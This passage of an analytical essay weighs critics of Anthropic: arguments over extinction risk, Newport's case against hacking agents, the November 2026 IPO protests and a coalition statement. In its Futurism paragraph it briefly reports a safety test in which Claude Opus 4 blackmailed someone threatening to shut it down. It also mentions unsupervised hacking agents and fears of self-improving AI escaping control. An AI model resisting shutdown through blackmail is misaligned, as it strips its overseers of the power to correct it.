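Present and future harms have become harder to separate since then. People have used Claude for fraud and to steal data from the Mexican government. The attack on Hugging Face was a present harm, but connected critics also treat it as evidence of what more capable systems will do. Khlaaf's complaint is strongest when applied to everyday failures, such as a wrong answer to a medical question, which will never approach a threshold for catastrophe.

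The charge that talk of extinction is a sales technique is older. After the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its extinction statement in 2023, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reports that Baker thought such warnings distracted regulators from biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and climate damage. Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, answered that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to address only those. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff said most of the executives who had signed meant well, but he thought they were bluffing, like someone who shouts "hold me back!" before a fight.

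Futurism's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* applies the same suspicion to Anthropic's safety tests. In one test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a person who had threatened to shut it down. Anthropic later blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. Futurism's writer thinks AI companies advertise such threats so they can sell the solutions. The technology journalist Brian Merchant makes a milder case in WNYC's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou*, where he discusses how the company's image as the "ethical AI company" seems to have helped its valuation.

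Merchant can be right even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere, since a true warning can also make a product look powerful. The claim that the staff are pretending is much harder to believe. Jacob Coxon, who had just given up his job, denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). Also, if every published fault is treated as an advertisement, a company has no honest way to disclose one. Connected critics generally want the labs to publish more of these faults.

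Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have a different explanation for the warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A rich lab might, for example, support safety rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Amodei replied that Anthropic had disagreed with only one proposed amendment to Trump's main budget bill that year, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. His reply answers the suggestion that Anthropic was fighting the whole administration, but it doesn't address whether regulation would suit the company.

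### Newport's argument from Anthropic's own beliefs

An outside critic doesn't have to decide whether AI could kill everyone in order to say that Anthropic should stop. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, argues mainly from what the company's own staff believe. He wrote the essay the day after Coxon resigned. His argument comes to this:

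1. Anthropic's staff believe that the technology they are building could kill everyone.
2. They admit that they have no plan yet for preventing it.
3. People who believe both of these things should stop building it.

Newport has good evidence for the first two premises. Evan Hubinger put the risk above 10% within a decade and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior staff tend to be more worried. Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but neither premise requires that they can.

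Anthropic's leaders also hold the third premise, the disputed one, that somebody else will build the technology if they don't, and probably with less care. If Newport argues from their beliefs, he has to include this one. He could answer that it is too convenient, or that people are responsible for what they build whatever their rivals do. Either answer leads him to the disagreement between Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz over whether careful people should leave the labs, and doesn't settle it. Newport also goes further than his evidence when he writes that the engineers "declared that they have no interest in stopping". Hubinger had written that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

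Newport's other argument is about agents and doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. An agent, he explains, is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and records the result. Most agents are fairly harmless, but those in the summer's attacks had hacking tools, few limits and a model with its guardrails removed, and they ran for long periods without supervision. Newport compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He wants companies to stop making this kind of agent more powerful, which he thinks would cost Anthropic and OpenAI almost no revenue.

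This gives lawmakers something to restrict even if they regard extinction as science fiction. However, the restriction seems likely to sacrifice more than estimated, because customers also want agents that can work for days on ordinary software, and improving that ability also makes hacking agents more capable. A connected critic would add that a powerful model is itself the danger, because a thief who copies its weights can supply any hacking tools the company withheld.

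The columnist Parmy Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, finds the same contradiction at Anthropic and asks why an intelligence explosion would be any safer if it started there. Soares asks much the same question and answers that it wouldn't be. Olson is more inclined to doubt that the explosion will happen. She quotes Amjad Masad, who expects bottlenecks that will take years to overcome and whose company, Replit, builds on Anthropic's models. She also recalls that the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and she thinks it makes more sense to worry about cybersecurity and privacy.

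### The two groups on five questions

| Question | Connected critics | Outside critics |
|---|---|---|
| Is the catastrophic risk real? | Yes, with estimates from about 10% to near certainty | Many doubt it, and others argue without it |
| What is the lab's main wrong? | It builds what it says could kill everyone, and has broken its word about the precautions | It harms people now, oversells its technology or seeks control of the industry |
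| Is it better or worse than its rivals? | More careful than most, though some think it does more damage | Often much the same, though accelerationists single it out |
| Are its leaders sincere? | Usually yes about the danger, but many distrust their promises | Opinions range from salesmen to religious believers |
| What would put things right? | A pause, a halt or a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) | Rules on present harms, a boycott or, for accelerationists, less regulation |

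The table classifies critics by their arguments, so a critic's place in it is a poor guide to how much the critic knows. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his complaint that the companies aren't being careful enough and notes that he isn't especially worried about extinction. That makes him an outside critic, though he has seen far more of a lab's safety work than most members of the AI risk community.

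Mowshowitz's view of Anthropic is mixed. He says talking to its technical staff can be very different from talking to people at other labs, because Anthropic's staff have a much greater sense of responsibility. He still finds their grasp of the difficulties woefully insufficient, and has met people there who expect to "muddle through" because they run things better than their rivals. He thinks OpenAI's problems go deeper. Coxon, who worked at both companies, said neither was acting responsibly. Max Tegmark, in the Future of Life Institute's announcement, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" over RSI.

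These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Mowshowitz is judging how a company thinks and behaves, while Tegmark is judging how far it has advanced a dangerous technology. The most careful lab could also speed up the field the most. Outside critics have less reason to rank the labs at all. If they object that chatbots give bad answers or that armies use AI to choose targets, the relevant differences are between products and contracts, and a founder's beliefs about superintelligence are hardly relevant.

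Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Sincerity is a defence against Sacks's charge that they are running a scheme, even if their warnings are false, but it makes Newport's charge more serious. Newport thinks the leaders see themselves as prophets of a "Messianic age", and people who believe their work may end the world have less excuse for continuing than people who only say so to raise money.

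### The protests of 19 November 2026

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, people protested at the Nasdaq building in New York and at the company's headquarters in San Francisco. Most protesters in New York were concerned about money and the uses of AI, while most in San Francisco were concerned about losing control of it.

The campaign Stop Funding Billionaires helped organise the New York protest, according to Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’*. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, citing The Guardian, put the crowd at about 30, and Mother Jones' *This is familiar territory* (2026) put it at "a few dozen". Police arrested at least four people who had rushed to block the building's front door, according to Joe Wilkins' *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (2026).

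The organisers' main argument was about pensions. Many retirement funds track a stock index, so they must buy a large company's shares once it joins the index. The campaign says Wall Street changed its rules to bring newly listed AI companies into these funds sooner. People who invested before the listing can then sell, while savers still hold the shares if the price falls. Jose Gonzalez, a researcher at the anti-poverty group New York Communities for Change, compared AI with the housing bubble that burst in 2008, when he linked arms with others to stop evictions. Many of the people he works with are teachers, bus drivers and sanitation workers who depend on the city's $326 billion pension fund.

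The first day's trading illustrates the worry on a small scale, though one day's prices aren't enough to judge whether AI is a bubble. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, so someone who bought at the opening price had lost about 13% by the end of the day, while an investor who paid $83 was up about 17%.

Other complaints in New York concerned police surveillance cameras, immigration enforcement, the water that data centres use and the American military's use of Claude in the war with Iran. One of those arrested summed up the demands as "freeze reckless AI development" and no bailout when the bubble bursts.

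Estimates of the San Francisco crowd vary more. UA.News reports about three dozen people from two groups by 11:00, which may be an early count. Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026), an AFP report, gives around a hundred, and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) gives over a hundred. Sydney von Arx of the group Ban RSI called for a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement. The crowd chanted for human control, according to Africanews' *Protesters demand human control over AI after Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and one sign expanded RSI as "Really stupid idea". Later that day, members of Stop AI blocked the entrance and police arrested around four people.

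Two former lab researchers, Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, joined the San Francisco protest. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* quotes Coxon on the share sale: "It literally doesn't matter whether they invest. We have to stop RSI." He wanted Anthropic to lobby governments and work with other companies for a complete ban. Gonzalez thought it did matter who invested, and had come to Times Square for that reason.

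Even so, people on both sides worried about what shareholders would do to the company. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong feared that a public listing would push Anthropic to protect its lead by developing AI more aggressively. Shaunna Thomas of the campaign group Guardrails Action similarly thought that Anthropic's legal status as a public benefit corporation would not remove the pressure for profit. In October, Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's finances as its comptroller, had written to Anthropic asking it to postpone the listing and deal with the "unprecedented risks" of its technology. Some people in San Francisco were also worried about a bubble.

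The two groups' remedies overlap less than their worries do. A ban on RSI would not address surveillance or targeting, and a company could give up every military contract while still handing its research over to Claude. The two programmes might also conflict. A ban would take away something Anthropic advertises to investors, so it would probably lower the share price, and the pension funds would share the loss. If the bubble burst instead, labs would have less money to train larger models. Many connected critics would welcome that, but a burst is the disaster Gonzalez is trying to prevent. The two protests came closest to a common programme with the New York demand for a freeze, if the people who made it would accept a freeze that began with self-improvement.

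### The MisAnthropic Statement

CAIS had published *The MisAnthropic Statement* the day before. The National counted at least 80 signatories. Those from the AI risk community included Soares, Tegmark, Hendrycks and the leaders of PauseAI. The outside critics included Gary Marcus; Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence tests AI systems for their effects on people; and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who dismissed fears of runaway AI in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the accelerationist movement, also signed, as did Émile Torres, who is listed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist". TESCREAL is an acronym that Torres and Gebru use for a group of futurist ideologies, including effective altruism, and it describes some of the other signatories.

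*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything." In his view, they shared alarm at a company that had convinced itself its own dominance was "the greater good".

The statement has three parts, and each camp can get to its signature by a different route.

| The signatories' claim | Someone who fears extinction can sign because | Someone who puts present harms first can sign because | An accelerationist can sign because |
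|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic warns about RSI but "races to build it first" | The warning is right | The company contradicts itself | One company could gain too much power |
| It trades on its safety reputation while weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation" | The pledges mattered, and the laws it wants are too weak | The reputation hides harm to people now | The laws it wants would protect it from competition |
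| It is "not a safe AI company" and wants power "in the name of the greater good" | Nobody can safely build superintelligence yet | Its products already hurt people | No self-appointed guardian should control AI |

The first claim holds if Anthropic has warned that self-improving AI would escape human control and is building it anyway, whether or not the warning is correct. The company's publications establish the warning, and METR's findings support much of the rest, although Anthropic says its current work isn't yet recursive self-improvement. The word "first" makes the claim easier for an accelerationist to accept because it suggests that the problem is one company winning, whereas Soares would object just as much to a company that came second.

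The second claim is the least precise. The signatories say Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly". It did weaken them, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February 2026 rewrite, which CAIS cites as its example, because Anthropic announced that rewrite itself. The word better fits the narrowing of the security standard in May 2025. "Self-serving" is even vaguer. CAIS accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York, as Mint reports, whereas Sacks complains that Anthropic wants too much regulation. These readings don't strictly contradict each other, since a law could in principle be too weak to stop a dangerous model and still burden small companies with paperwork. But evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The draft federal bill sets a high bar for suspending a model, which supports CAIS's reading.

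On the last claim, the camps come closest to sharing the belief that good intentions don't entitle a company to this much power, but they still disagree about what "unsafe" means. By Soares's standard no frontier lab is safe, so Anthropic would be unsafe even if it were the most careful lab in the world. Chowdhury might call a lab safe if people had tested its products properly for harm.

The signatories ask readers only to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power. Readers might do so by refusing to buy the shares, opposing the draft bill or asking Congress for a treaty. Soares wants a worldwide halt, which an accelerationist would regard as a far worse concentration of power than anything Anthropic has done. Torres and Pinker would presumably want something else. The coalition would probably split at once if Congress asked it to draft a law.

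The Future of Life Institute announced the statement on the day it was published, with a sentence that does not appear on the statement's own site. The sentence called on people to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". It may come from an earlier draft that was changed shortly before publication. Curbing political influence is closer to an actual demand than anything in the final text, and may have been harder for such a mixed group to accept.

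Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement. It had given a general answer to its critics in September. *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, in City AM, quotes a spokesperson saying that the world would benefit from "a lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace how it releases powerful models. Pacing releases doesn't directly address the signatories' concern, because a model can speed up AI research inside the company before its release. Amodei's proposals of 30 November, which also cover training and internal use, are a better answer, though he didn't present them as a reply to the coalition.

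The published list of signatories doesn't include Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo, Habryka, Mowshowitz or Coxon. Nobody has said whether the organisers asked them, so their absence doesn't mean that they refused. Hendrycks's claim about groups that were afraid to sign doesn't cover people who objected to the text. Few people in the community seem to have explained publicly why they didn't sign, but readers can easily guess one reason from what they have written elsewhere. Someone who thinks, like Mowshowitz, that Anthropic may be the best of the labs but still not good enough could accept most of the statement and dislike a campaign that singles Anthropic out. The organisers answer this objection in a paragraph above the statement, saying that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to get ahead.

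A more hostile objection came from outside the community. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* treats the statement as a quarrel between two groups of "doomers", one that wants Anthropic to control AI and one that wants governments to shut it down, and argues that both would take power from ordinary people. This description of the coalition is wrong because it leaves out the accelerationists and open-source advocates who signed. The criticism has more force against MIRI, because the halt MIRI wants would need intrusive enforcement, and people who ask for that can't object to concentrated power as such. They can still argue that governments acting under a treaty are accountable to somebody, while Anthropic's leaders mostly aren't. Accelerationists who signed would probably side with Dossier on this point.

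### Whether connected critics are gentler

Critics within the AI risk community often judge Anthropic's motives more generously than outside critics do, as someone who suspects the community of protecting its friends would expect. Mowshowitz regularly gives the company credit for decisions that cost it money, and Habryka thought it was right to abandon a scaling policy he considered unworkable. But some outside critics, including Rushkoff and Albergotti, have also been generous about motive, and some critics within the community have been harsh. Tegmark accuses the executives of being two-faced. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit that warns about AI risk, said during the San Francisco protest that some of Anthropic's employees had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

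A critic's tone is a poor guide to how much change they want. Newport calls the engineers' talk "deranged", which is harsher than most of what Mowshowitz writes, yet he asks the companies to give up only one type of agent. In 2023 Baker's institute asked for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. Thomas wants AI companies to pay for the harm they cause and workers to have a say in how employers use AI. Anthropic could meet all of these demands and still train larger models. The halt that Soares and MIRI call for would prevent that training, regardless of the tone of the request.

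The alleged wrongs also differ in size. If Gonzalez is right about the bubble, people will lose savings that a government could partly restore. If Kokotajlo is right, no one will survive. He compared autonomous AI development to something "a comic book supervillain mad scientist" would attempt. That is harsh language for a supposedly gentle critic, but hardly an exaggeration given his premises. Connected critics tend to sound mild when they compare Anthropic with OpenAI, but severe when they compare it with what they think the danger requires.

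The harshest charge from connected critics is that labs worried about AI make it seem acceptable to build, an argument an outside critic would have little reason to make. In a 2025 debate with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, the podcaster Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff were genuinely concerned about alignment. But he called the company perhaps the worst offender at "tractability washing", by which he seems to mean making an unsolved problem look manageable. If even the people who fear AI most are building it, he argued, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Miles partly disagreed. He thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, though he wished nobody were working towards superintelligence. A year later, he protested outside the company's headquarters.

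Nobody has measured how many people Anthropic's example has reassured, so Shapira's charge remains a plausible guess. The company can't answer it by behaving better, short of giving up building AI. By Shapira's reasoning, a lab does more of this harm when people trust it more. More careful tests and franker reports would therefore add to the harm, because they would make Anthropic's decision to build AI look better considered and its example more persuasive.
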